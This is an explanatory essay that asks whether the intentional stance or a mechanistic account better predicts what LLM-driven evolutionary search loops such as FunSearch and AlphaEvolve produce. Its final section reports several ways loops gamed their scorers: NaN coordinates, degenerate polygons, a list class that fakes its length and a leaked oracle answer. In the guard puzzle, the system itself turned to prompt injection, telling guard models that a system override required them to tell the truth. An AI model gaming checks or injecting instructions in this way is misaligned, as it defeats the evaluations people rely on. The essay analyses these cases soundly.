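# Does a language-model evolutionary search loop "want" high scores? Testing the intentional stance by its predictions

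## What is a language-model search loop, and what is the intentional stance?

A language-model search loop is software that uses a language model to improve computer programs repeatedly. The model writes a candidate program, fixed code runs it and returns a numerical score, and the loop gives the best candidates back to the model to use in its next attempts. Since 2023, researchers have used such loops to construct large combinatorial objects, find ways to multiply matrices with less computation, and assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The idea comes from genetic programming, an older branch of computer science in which hand-written editing rules generated the new candidates.

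People who watch a loop's scores climb for a few hours may be tempted to say that it wants a high score. The intentional stance, which Daniel Dennett set out in *Intentional Systems* (1971), gives a philosophical reason to talk this way. It is the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For a search loop, this gives the goal description, which is that the loop wants a high score and acts accordingly. The rival mechanistic account predicts the loop's behaviour from the probabilities of the language model's possible outputs, the rule that picks programs for reuse, the starting program and the budget.

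### One cycle of a loop

A packing problem illustrates the steps. The task is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles of any size inside a square with sides of length 1 and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Many studies of search loops use this task as a benchmark (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026, *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*). The target is 2.635, the sum that Google DeepMind's loop AlphaEvolve achieved in 2025. A plain five-by-five grid of circles with radius 0.1 gives 2.5, and a twenty-sixth circle in one of the gaps adds about 0.04.

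Before the first cycle, a person specifies the goal and supplies a seed program and a scorer. The seed program may be very poor, such as one that puts one circle in the middle and the others in rings around it. The scorer runs each candidate program, checks that the circles stay inside the square and don't overlap, and returns the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve also takes a description of the problem in ordinary language. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts working with AlphaEvolve, counts this description and the seed program among the ways users express their goal. The experts in the study spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards steered the system towards valid solutions.

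Then the cycle starts. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper on that system, fit one turn of it into six lines of code. The first line draws a parent program from the archive, the store of candidates and their scores. At the outset the archive holds only the seed; later the draw favours high scorers without shutting out the rest. The rule for FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, is public. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, put programs with identical scores on every test input into one cluster, and pick cluster *i* with probability

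P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where s_i is the cluster's score and T, the "temperature", sets how strongly the draw leans towards the top. Suppose the archive holds three packings that score 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. With T at 0.1, the best of them becomes the parent about two times in three and the worst about one time in eleven. Halve T and the share of the best rises to 87%. In FunSearch T falls steadily as programs accumulate, then jumps back to its starting value and falls again. Within a cluster, shorter programs have the better chance.

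Next the controller builds the prompt. The sample prompt in the AlphaEvolve white paper tells the model it is an expert software developer, shows it earlier programs and the current program with their scores, and asks for a new idea to improve the code. FunSearch's prompt is simpler. It contains two earlier versions of a function, the lower-scoring one first, named with the endings v0 and v1, followed by the header of a v2 whose body the model fills in. FunSearch's model therefore has mainly a pattern to continue, rather than a written instruction to improve. Romera-Paredes and colleagues doubt that their model makes much use of the problem's context, and prefer to see it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea.

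The proposer, the language model that writes candidates, then produces an edit. In AlphaEvolve, the edit usually consists of passages to find in the parent program and new passages to replace them. For the circles, it might replace the lines that lay out an outer ring with lines that lay out rows. The output is random, so the same prompt may produce a sensible change one time and a program that crashes the next. The scorer then runs the child program. If two circles overlap, the candidate is invalid, and FunSearch, for example, would discard it. If the packing is valid and the radii add up to 2.36, the program enters the archive with that score and can be chosen as a parent in the next round. A typical run repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

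The proposer's weights, the internal numbers set by training, normally stay fixed during the search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe their model as frozen. When the model writes a record packing, only the archive changes, and through it the later prompts. An exception is work by Surina and others, cited by Novikov and colleagues, that keeps training the model by reinforcement learning while the search runs. Otherwise, everything a loop has "learned" is in a list of programs and scores (AlphaEvolve can also evolve its own prompt instructions, which it keeps in a second such list). Novikov and colleagues tested what the list contributes by giving the model the same seed program every time. Results were markedly worse on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and the packing of spheres around a central sphere.

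Hugging Face's *OpenEvolve* (2025), the article that introduced an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, follows a run on the 26 circles from start to finish. The first program, with its rings, scored about 1.87. By generation 10 the best program had a hexagonal ring around a central circle and scored 2.18. By generation 100 it had staggered rows and scored 2.32, which is still worse than the plain grid worked out above. The final program reached 2.634 by using a standard numerical optimiser from a public software library to solve the whole problem, instead of placing circles by formula. However, between the two phases of the run the human operator enlarged the population and rewrote the prompt to suggest optimisation techniques, so the idea of using an optimiser did not come from the proposer and the scorer alone.

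### FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve

These three systems apply the same cycle to different inputs. FunSearch, from 2023, evolves one short function inside a human-written skeleton. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of points in a finite grid with no three on a line. For this problem, the skeleton adds points one at a time, and the evolved function only ranks the candidates for the next point. FunSearch used a small, fast model and drew on the order of a million samples. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and can optimize for several scores at once. It uses stronger models and needs only thousands of samples. Google also offers it as a commercial service. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* assigns the models, the archive and the prompt builder to Google, and the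 scorer to the customer.

OpenEvolve has the same parts as AlphaEvolve but lets users plug in almost any language model and inspect every rule. According to *OpenEvolve*, its documentation on PyPI (the public index of Python packages), a run is exactly reproducible because every component starts from a fixed random seed. This also requires the model's provider to return the same text for the same seed.

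FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve all split the archive into "islands", subpopulations that evolve separately. With a single pool, an early lucky design would soon supply nearly all the parents, and the search would settle around it. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the half of its islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. OpenEvolve periodically copies good programs from one island to the next. AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve also borrow from MAP-Elites, a method that sorts candidates into a grid by features such as length and keeps the best one in each cell. This lets an unusual packing survive even when more common kinds score higher. With its sample settings, OpenEvolve puts three top programs and two chosen to be different into each prompt, along with error messages from earlier attempts.

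FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also differ in what a candidate program does. FunSearch's programs build the object directly, while AlphaEvolve often evolves programs that search for it, which *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) calls search mode. Each candidate starts from the best construction so far, runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best object it finds. In the circle-packing example, a candidate might slightly move and enlarge the circles millions of times, keeping the changes that help. A call to the model is slow and expensive, but the program it produces can then do a great deal of computation without further calls. Georgiev and colleagues found that programs that search broadly may do best early in a run, and that programs that make small refinements take over near the end. Search mode therefore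 involves an outer search over programs and an inner search over packings, and the remark that "the system is looking for a better packing" could refer to either.

Loops also differ in their proposer. In most open-source loops, it answers one prompt and retains nothing. Ishibashi and colleagues instead used a coding agent, a language model that can read files, run tests, consult the archive and correct its own errors over many steps before it submits a program. It seems more natural to describe such an agent as having goals, and findings about single-shot loops may not apply to it.

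### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett introduced his stances with the example of a person playing chess against a computer. The player could take the physical stance and predict the computer's move by tracing electrical energy through its circuits. This would work in principle, but Dennett thought it pointless labour except for predicting breakdowns, such as an unplugged computer's failure to reply. A player who knows the program can take the design stance, ignoring the materials and following the program's instructions to work out the move, provided that the machine functions as designed. But by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The player can instead take the intentional stance, which means working out the best move given the rules and the aim of winning, and expecting the computer to make it. This also assumes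 that the program is well designed, so a quirk or lapse in it can make the prediction fail without warning.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gave a procedure for using the stance. The predictor treats the object as a rational agent, works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and which desires it ought to have, and then predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. For the packing loop, the beliefs would be roughly the contents of the archive (which layouts earned which scores), the desire would be a larger sum of radii, and the prediction would be that the loop tries whatever seems most likely to raise that sum. Such a prediction rarely picks out a single action. Dennett observed that in a typical chess position many moves are legal but perhaps half a dozen have anything to be said for them, so the stance is useful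 because it narrows the options.

Dennett also saw that the intentional stance can be applied too easily. If we treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, it behaves exactly as predicted. Dennett objects that the beliefs and desires add no predictive power, since everyone already knew what the lectern would do. The same objection applies to predicting that a search loop's best recorded score will never go down. The software keeps the best program it has seen, so a rising record is not evidence that the loop wants high scores.

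Another of his examples shows a real gain, where the same prediction takes far less information. A human being competes at prediction with a Martian who can compute the path of every particle. Both overhear one side of a telephone call in which Mrs Gardner learns that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but needs an enormous amount of additional information, down to the car's braking at a junction miles away.

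Dennett gave two conditions for the intentional stance to be useful: there is reason to think the system is well designed for its goal, and predicting its behavior from its design or physics is impractical. Natural selection can satisfy the first condition. If creatures on an unknown planet evolved, they will respond in broadly suitable ways to common events in their surroundings, so a visitor can start guessing what they want. Search loops meet the two conditions only in part. Selection acts on the candidate programs, which is good reason to expect the survivors to suit the scorer, but it does not act on the proposer, which was trained earlier on other material. The controller is only a few lines long, so its behavior can be predicted entirely from its design. The proposer's inner workings can't be predicted this way, although one can sample its answers to a given prompt repeatedly.

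Dennett argued in 1971 that a successful intentional prediction cannot confirm any particular account of a system's internal workings, because it does not assume one. Ten years later he made the stronger claim that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. He defended that claim again in "Real Patterns", and it remains disputed. Comparing the predictions does not require settling that dispute.

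### The question, and two terms

We can test the intentional stance on one loop with a fixed proposer, scorer, selection rule, seed program and budget. One forecaster gets the task, the scorer and the statement that the loop wants a high score. Another gets the selection rule, the seed program, the budget and a large sample of the proposer's outputs. Both commit to their forecasts before the run. The forecaster who is right more often wins. If they tie, the one who needed less information wins, as in the contest with the Martian. Forecasts that anyone could have made without either description don't count for either forecaster.

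The forecasts have to be about how often an outcome occurs, because runs of the same loop can produce different results. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran FunSearch 140 times on cap sets in eight dimensions and found the record set of 512 points in four of those runs, though the supposed desire was the same in all 140.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) build a mathematical model in which a theorist attributes goals and beliefs to a system whenever its behaviour is optimal given those goals and beliefs. They treat mechanistic and goal-based descriptions as two explanations of the same behaviour, so one need not be false for the other to be true. They prove that every system has some goal-based description, though it may be trivial, so we learn nothing from the mere fact that one fits a search loop. They also prove that a description in terms of goals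 and beliefs can single out a system uniquely only if the system is deterministic. A loop that samples its edits at random is not deterministic, so within their model a goal-based description leaves some of its behaviour open, however well the goal is stated.

No published study has directly compared the two forecasters on a loop of this kind. The evidence comes from records of actual runs and from related experiments, in which two kinds of outcome recur.

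A scorer exploit is a candidate that scores high through a gap in the scorer without solving the intended problem. Suppose the packing scorer rejects a program if the distance between two centres is smaller than the sum of the two radii, or if a circle crosses an edge of the square. A candidate returns 1,000 for every radius and "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results, for every coordinate. Testing whether this value is smaller or larger than any number always gives false, so the scorer detects no overlap or crossing and awards 26,000 points.

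A loop makes a rediscovery when it finds a technique or result that people already knew. Suppose that after 300 proposals the best program places the circles in staggered rows, like a honeycomb, though neither the seed program nor the prompt contained the idea. The program would look the same under either of two explanations. On the goal description, the loop found staggered rows because they leave smaller gaps and so raise the score. On the mechanistic account, it found them because the proposer's training text contains many honeycomb arrangements, and the proposer would eventually have written one whatever the scorer rewarded.

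## What does each description predict, and how can the predictions be scored?

One forecaster relies on the statement that the search loop "wants a high score." The other knows the proposer, the selection rule and the budget. To make a forecast, each has to assign a probability to every program that might come out best in a run, and each can start from a short formula.

### A formula for the goal description

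The goal forecaster can give each candidate program x the probability

p(x) ∝ p0(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where s(x) is the program's score, p0(x) is the probability it would get if scores made no difference, and β is the strength of pursuit. The sign ∝ means that the forecaster rescales the results to add up to 1. With β at zero, the forecast is simply p0. With β at 10, a program gains a factor of about 2.7 on any program that scores 0.1 less. As β grows without limit, only the top scorers keep any probability.

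Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, derive this formula for an agent with a limited capacity to deliberate. The agent starts from habits, p0, and pays a cost for departing from them. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a short proof that the formula is the only distribution that maximises

E[s(x)] − (1/β) · KL(p ‖ p0)

where E[s(x)] is the average score and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p departs from p0. The formula is therefore kinder to the goal description than perfect rationality would be, because it allows for an agent that wants the best program and often settles for less. However, the same distribution can arise without any deliberation. Ortega and colleagues show that a procedure produces it exactly if it draws candidates at random from p0 and accepts each with a probability that rises exponentially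 with its score.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of p0. A uniform p0 gives the goal description in its pure form, which treats all candidates as equally likely before the scores come in and ignores the mechanism. Real proposers are far from uniform. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models edit small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid edit, whatever its quality. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the edits led back to a program structure the chain had already visited. The random edits of classical genetic programming did not converge in a comparable way. In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked models for words whose letters, numbered by their place in the alphabet, add up to 100. In 20,000 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced five different valid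 words and GPT-5 Nano produced 645.

The forecaster can instead set p0 to the proposer's distribution, which they can estimate by sampling the proposer with selection switched off. The forecast is then a hybrid that uses half of the mechanistic account. Its only remaining claim is that exp(β · s) describes what happens to the proposals better than the selection rule and the budget do.

For the simplest selection rule, drawing n candidates and keeping the best, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) show in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that that claim is exactly true only if the probability that a candidate scores below a given level rises exponentially with that level, up to a maximum score. In that case β is proportional to n − 1, so the "strength of pursuit" only measures the budget.

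### A formula for the mechanistic account

The mechanistic account starts from a propensity q, the probability that the proposer produces a given kind of candidate in one attempt. One attempt misses with probability 1 − q, and N attempts all miss with probability (1 − q)^N. The loop therefore finds the candidate at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N

The score does not appear in this formula. It matters only after a candidate program exists, when the selection rule decides whether that program becomes a parent. At q = 0.01, the loop has a 50% chance of a find within 69 proposals and a 95% chance within about 300.

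The formula assumes that the forecaster knows q, that q stays the same throughout the run, and that the proposals are independent. A small q is hard to measure. If a candidate never appears in 10,000 sampled outputs, q could still plausibly be as high as 0.0003, which would mean a 26% chance of finding it in 1,000 proposals.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of a set of prompts was to draw out an unwanted answer. They fitted a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale and extended it to estimate the risk for larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They assume that later prompts resemble earlier ones, which is doubtful for a loop whose archive keeps changing.

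A forecaster who is unsure of q should average the formula over the possible values of q, not insert the average q into the formula. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0.02 or zero. Inserting the average, 0.01, gives a 99.996% chance of a find in 1,000 proposals, but the right answer is 50%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to do this for a set of test problems of unequal difficulty, by fitting a distribution of propensities to the observed successes and averaging the formula over that distribution.

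A search loop breaks the independence assumption by design, because its later prompts depend on its earlier finds. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) shows the effect in an experiment on programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. Each run used 64 proposals from the same model. The best score improved little after the first few draws when the model received only the task prompt, but it kept improving when an evolutionary loop built later proposals on earlier programs.

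When propensities change from step to step, the chance of at least one find in N steps is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_N), where each q is the chance of a find at that step if all earlier steps have missed. This formula remains correct under feedback, but nobody knows the later q values before the run, so the forecaster has to simulate how the archive might develop. A faithful simulation can take nearly as much compute as running the loop.

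### Two loopholes

Suppose a scorer has two loopholes. A program that exploits loophole A scores 1.00, and the proposer produces one once in 100,000 attempts (q = 0.00001). A program that exploits loophole B scores 0.60, and the proposer produces one once in 100 attempts (q = 0.01). All other programs score zero, the loop keeps the best program it has seen, and the propensities stay fixed for now.

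| Proposals | Chance that the loop has found A | Chance that the loop has found B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 99.996% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 100,000 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | almost 100% |

The goal description with a uniform p0 favours A at every budget because A scores higher. This forecast is wrong in about 99 of 100 runs after 1,000 proposals, but right in nearly all runs after a million. The chance of having found A passes one half at about 69,000 proposals. With these propensities, a loop that draws thousands of samples, like AlphaEvolve, would usually end with B, and one that draws a million, like FunSearch, would almost always end with A.

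A defender of the goal description could reply that the loop wants A but doesn't know about it yet. Dennett's procedure does include working out which beliefs the system ought to have. But to predict when the loop will "learn" of A, the predictor needs q and N, so the forecast then comes from the mechanistic account.

Biologists have found the same pattern in evolution. In *The arrival of the frequent*, Schaper and Louis (2014) simulated populations of RNA molecules, where far more sequences fold into some shapes than into others. The common shapes could take over a population even when much fitter but rarer shapes were potentially within reach. The review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) adds that frequent forms appear orders of magnitude sooner than rare ones.

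Feedback can make A more or less likely to come out best. Suppose that once the loop has found B, every later edit starts from B. If one such edit in a thousand produces A, then A comes out best in about 59% of runs of 1,000 proposals, instead of 1%. If edits of B never produce A, then A comes out best only when the loop finds it before B, which happens in about one run in a thousand, however long the loop continues.

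### Scoring the forecasts

If a forecaster gave probability p to what happened, their logarithmic score is ln p, the natural logarithm of p. A probability of 100% scores 0, the maximum, while 50% scores −0.69, 1% scores −4.61, and 0% scores minus infinity. A goal forecaster who is certain that the loop will always find the best program can therefore lose the whole contest if the loop fails in one run.

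The rule also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an outcome has a 70% chance can expect a score of −0.61 if they say 70%, but −1.39 if they exaggerate and say 99%.

The next table applies the rule to the two loopholes after 1,000 proposals. The forecasters predict whether the best program will use A, B or neither, and the last column gives their average score over many runs. The "best β" is the value that gives the formula its highest average score, so using it favors the goal description and the hybrid.

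| Forecast | A | B | Neither | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal description, uniform p0, β = 10 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.004% | −3.98 |
| Equal thirds | 33% | 33% | 33% | −1.10 |
| Goal description, uniform p0, best β (0.43) | 40% | 34% | 26% | −1.08 |
| Hybrid, best β (12) | 10% | 84% | 6% | −0.20 |
| Mechanistic account | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.004% | −0.06 |

A confident goal forecaster does much worse than dividing the probability equally among the outcomes, and even with the best β it barely does better than that. The hybrid does far better, but no value of β makes it match the true frequencies. If β is low enough to keep A rare, the hybrid predicts too many runs with neither loophole, and if β is higher, it predicts A too often. The best β also depends on the budget, even when the scorer and the proposer stay the same. For a million proposals, it is about 42.

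This comparison favours the mechanistic account because it assumes that the account has the right propensities and that independence fully holds. If B is a stepping stone to A, as in the 59% case, a mechanistic forecaster who still assumes independence scores −2.73 on average, while the goal forecaster with β at 10 scores −1.65. Both would have scored better by giving each outcome a probability of one third. A mechanistic forecaster who correctly simulated the feedback would average −0.68. The goal description can beat a poor mechanistic account, so a fair test has to use a good mechanistic account.

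A formula with enough adjustable parameters can fit any record, so extra parameters need a penalty. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, penalize this flexibility by combining the forecasts of all the versions of a description, each with a prior weight. If a version has prior weight w, the combined forecast scores at most ln(1/w) worse than that version over the whole experiment. For a goal forecaster who allows 50 equally weighted values of β, the penalty is at most ln 50, or 3.9. For a mechanistic forecaster who allows 50 values for each of two propensities, it is at most 7.8. In the example, if both receive the full penalty, the mechanistic forecaster makes up the difference within four runs. A propensity that the forecaster measured in advance needs no penalty because it wasn't fitted to the run, but it counts as extra information if the two forecasters tie.

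No penalty helps if the forecasters can choose their terms after seeing the result. Any behaviour fits some goal, so a goal forecaster who has seen a run end with B could decide that the loop wanted a reliable score rather than a high one. A mechanistic forecaster could likewise adjust q to fit the result.

A forecaster could also rescue a failed forecast by choosing the budget afterward. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, compared three search strategies on five tasks, varying the number of independent starts and the number of iterations per start. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single start was the best with forty. Before the loop starts, both forecasters should therefore write down the budget, the number of runs, the possible outcomes, the rule for sorting programs into them, and their probabilities. In a related training experiment, Lyu,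 Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, recorded in advance which loophole they predicted a model would exploit first.

### Measuring the gain from assuming a goal

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's stances into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which acts to maximise some reward. For each description they combine many versions into one forecast, and they give the two descriptions equal odds at the start. After observing the system's behaviour, they calculate

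P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the probability that the combined forecast gave to the observed behaviour.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Under the device description, the triangle reacts only to its last move and the cell in front of it, while under the agent description it heads for one of the balloons and makes occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description had a total loss (the log score with its sign reversed) of 18.0 and the agent description 37.5, so the device description predicted much better. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the losses were 18.2 for the device and 11.3 for the agent, which makes the agent description about 940 times as probable as the device description.

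The verdict can depend on which versions of each description are allowed. In another trajectory, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards a second. The device description, with a loss of 64.5, did better than an agent with a single fixed goal (92.1) but worse than an agent that could change goals (30.3). A high probability for one description may also mean only that the other is slightly worse. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the calculation gave a 92% probability that it was a device, with losses of 141.6 for the device and 144.1 for the agent. Both did worse than chance, since equal odds on the four moves would have given a loss of 138.6.

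*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether this method can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle, because one system can usually be interpreted as an agent in many ways. For a search loop, it is safer to use the calculation to compare forecasts than to test whether the loop is an agent.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, compares the goal forecast with chance instead of with a device. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define it for a system whose behaviour may be anything from random to perfect. For one decision among k options, the definition comes to

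MEG = max over β of E[ln p_β(d) − ln(1/k)]

Here d is the option the system takes, E averages over its actual behaviour, and p_β is the goal formula with a uniform p0. So MEG is the average log score of the best-fitting goal forecast, minus the score of a random guess.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right and moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best goal-based forecast gives the cheese a probability of 80% and scores −0.50 on average. A forecast of 50% for each direction averages −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for two options.

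If we treat a run with the two loopholes as one decision among three options, its MEG is 0.015 after 1,000 proposals and 1.10, practically the maximum, after a million. The software, the scorer and the supposed desire are the same in both cases, so a MEG value for a loop means little unless the number of proposals is also given.

MEG's main limitation for search loops is that it compares a goal's predictions with random guessing. A good mechanistic forecast may beat random guessing by just as much. After a million proposals, the mechanistic account predicts A with 99.995% confidence, so the goal description can add almost nothing to the prediction.

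MacDermott and colleagues name other limits of MEG. It depends on the choice of variables, so sorting programs into three kinds can give a different value from treating each program as a separate option. Measuring it requires running different policies in the system's environment, so a record of past behaviour is not enough. MEG is also as high for a system that consistently seeks the lowest score as for one that seeks the highest. It is lower when a goal is easy to reach, because success is then weaker evidence that the system is pursuing it. In a small grid world, MEG for the true reward fell as the researchers enlarged the target area, even though the policies remained optimal.

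Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that measures of this kind show only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. FunSearch raises the same problem because it is more likely to choose shorter programs as parents when scores are identical. One forecaster could say that it wants high scores, and another that it wants high scores from short programs. Forecasters can agree on the wording before a contest, but the result then applies only to that wording.

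In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) propose a different ratio, which compares how likely a behaviour is among policies optimised for randomly chosen rewards with how likely it is among random policies. This ratio also measures the gain over chance.

### Where the two descriptions disagree

The second experiment by Song and colleagues comes close to testing the two descriptions directly against each other. They recorded 50,228 steps in which a system built from several language models turned one mathematical expression into another while trying to fit data. They looked for a single quantity that the steps tended to reduce. Of the 9,769 transitions that occurred with a probability above 5%, 69.6% lowered this quantity and 25.8% raised it. A goal-like description therefore fit the direction of most of these transitions.

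But Song and colleagues inferred this quantity from the models' own transitions, and it is not the same as the score. They note that the expressions the models favoured did not necessarily fit the data better. If the models were moving towards anything, it was the kind of expression they tend to write. In the hybrid formula, this is a finding about p0, and it does not support the claim that the system wants a high score. The researchers also did not compare their description with a mechanistic forecast made before the run.

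A direct test should focus on observations that the two descriptions predict differently. In the table, the goal description has a uniform p0.

| Observation | Goal description | Mechanistic account |
|---|---|---|
| A rare program scores more than a common one, and the budget is small | The loop ends with the rare program | The loop ends with the common program |
| Two programs have equal scores but unequal propensities | Both appear equally often | The program with the higher propensity appears more often |
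| The operator replaces the proposer and keeps the scorer | The results stay the same | The results change with the new propensities |
| The operator picks parents at random instead of by score | All kinds of program become equally common | The proposer's usual kinds remain common |
| The operator raises the payoff of the best program before the loop has found it | The program appears more often | The program appears no more often than before |

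The hybrid predicts the same direction of effect as the mechanistic account in the second, third and fourth rows, because it uses the proposer's own distribution. In the first row, its prediction depends on β. With the two loopholes, it favours B if β is below about 17 and A if β is higher.

The last row separates the hybrid from the mechanistic account. If the operator raises A's payoff from 1.00 to 10, the hybrid with an unchanged β predicts that A will appear far more often. The mechanistic account predicts no change, because the score of a program that does not yet exist cannot affect the archive. However, if the proposer can read the scorer's code, as some coding agents can, the higher payoff might change what it writes, and the forecaster would have to measure the proposer's propensities again.

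## Does "it wants a high score" predict that loops will exploit their scorers?

A scorer exploit looks like good evidence that a loop wants a high score. A program that reports radii of 1,000 is useless for packing circles, but a loop that wanted points would prefer it to any valid packing. A forecaster who relies on the goal description should expect an exploit wherever a gap in the scorer lets one score higher than a valid solution. The mechanistic forecaster also expects exploits if the proposer is likely enough to write one within the budget, because the selection rule then keeps it and the loop builds on it. The forecasts differ when the proposer changes and the scorer stays the same, because only the mechanistic forecaster then expects the number of exploits to change.

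### Gaps that loops have used

Several documented cases come from mathematics, where a scorer often has to approximate something exact. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, one of which asks whether there is a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. Terence Tao, who worked on the project, wrote in a blog post, copied online as neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*, that the first scorer accepted distances that were only approximately equal. The candidates that exploited this were degenerate polygons, with some corners extremely close together or far apart. If four corners lie almost on one spot, any other corner is almost equally far from all four. The researchers repaired the scorer by rescaling every polygon to the same overall size and dividing the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, so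 that a shortest side of 0.001 multiplies the error by a million. With this scorer, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance, which were already known to exist, but none with four.

The project's first problem concerned the overlap between a function and shifted copies of itself. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scorer estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which uses the function's values at a limited number of points. The estimate can be badly wrong if the function swings wildly between those points. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always found such a function eventually, with an impossibly high score. They would now allow only step functions of limited height and fixed step width, a restriction that had worked on similar problems. The word "always" is the closest their paper comes to giving a rate. The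 goal description predicts this result, but the evidence covers only one problem.

Other gaps opened because the scorer relied on a language model. In a guessing game, the candidate programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. A correct guess earned 1,000 units, checking the function's value at a point cost 1, and a question to an "oracle" cost 10. The oracle was a cheap language model that knew the function and had instructions not to reveal it. But when a program asked whether the function was periodic, the oracle sometimes repeated the whole formula. The best programs soon specialised in asking questions that got the formula quickly. The researchers then restricted the oracle to "yes" and "no" and counted anything else as "yes". This closed the gap but left the programs with an unreliable oracle, because the cheap model often answered incorrectly.

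The most striking case was a logic puzzle in which three guards stand in front of three doors that hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about the first door's prize. A candidate program may ask two yes/no questions before it opens a door, and its score is its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found questions that logically guarantee the $110, but they earned only $83 on average because the cheap language models that played the guards made mistakes on questions of the form "If I were to ask you…". Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The proposer then wrote that it would use prompt injection, which means giving a language model text that overrides its instructions, and "attack the framework of the simulation itself". Later candidates told the guards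 that a system error or override required them to speak the truth, and the last of these candidates won $110 every time.

A goal forecaster could have predicted this turn knowing only that the honest method had stalled and that manipulation scored higher. The mechanistic forecaster would have needed to know how readily the proposer suggests prompt injection when it sees that its questions confuse a language model. However, the incentive to manipulate came from the scorer's own errors. If the guards had followed their rules reliably, the honest questions would already have earned the maximum score, and tricking the guards would have gained nothing.

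Sometimes the scorer tests only part of what the prompt asks for, and a loop can score well without any trick. For a tiling puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Georgiev and his co-workers asked AlphaEvolve for a method that works on square grids of every size, but they tested candidates only on grids whose side is a perfect square, such as 16 or 25. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for those sizes, but its results for other sizes were uneven. This fits the goal description, which refers to the score rather than the instructions. It fits the mechanistic account equally well, because results on other sizes played no part in selection. Testing candidates on all sizes would make the scorer match the prompt.

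A scorer can also be exploited when it relies on a candidate program's own code to measure the result. One of the 11 mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reported that AlphaEvolve had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". In Python, the programming language of these experiments, a list's length comes from the list's own code. A program can therefore define a new kind of list that returns a false length, and a scorer that measures length this way will accept it. One repair is to have the scorer check the returned object's type and reject anything but an ordinary list. The developers of AlphaEvolve's interface also added a "critique agent", a language model that checks each new set-up for known kinds of exploit before the run begins. It caught common exploits, but users still often found new ones during their runs.

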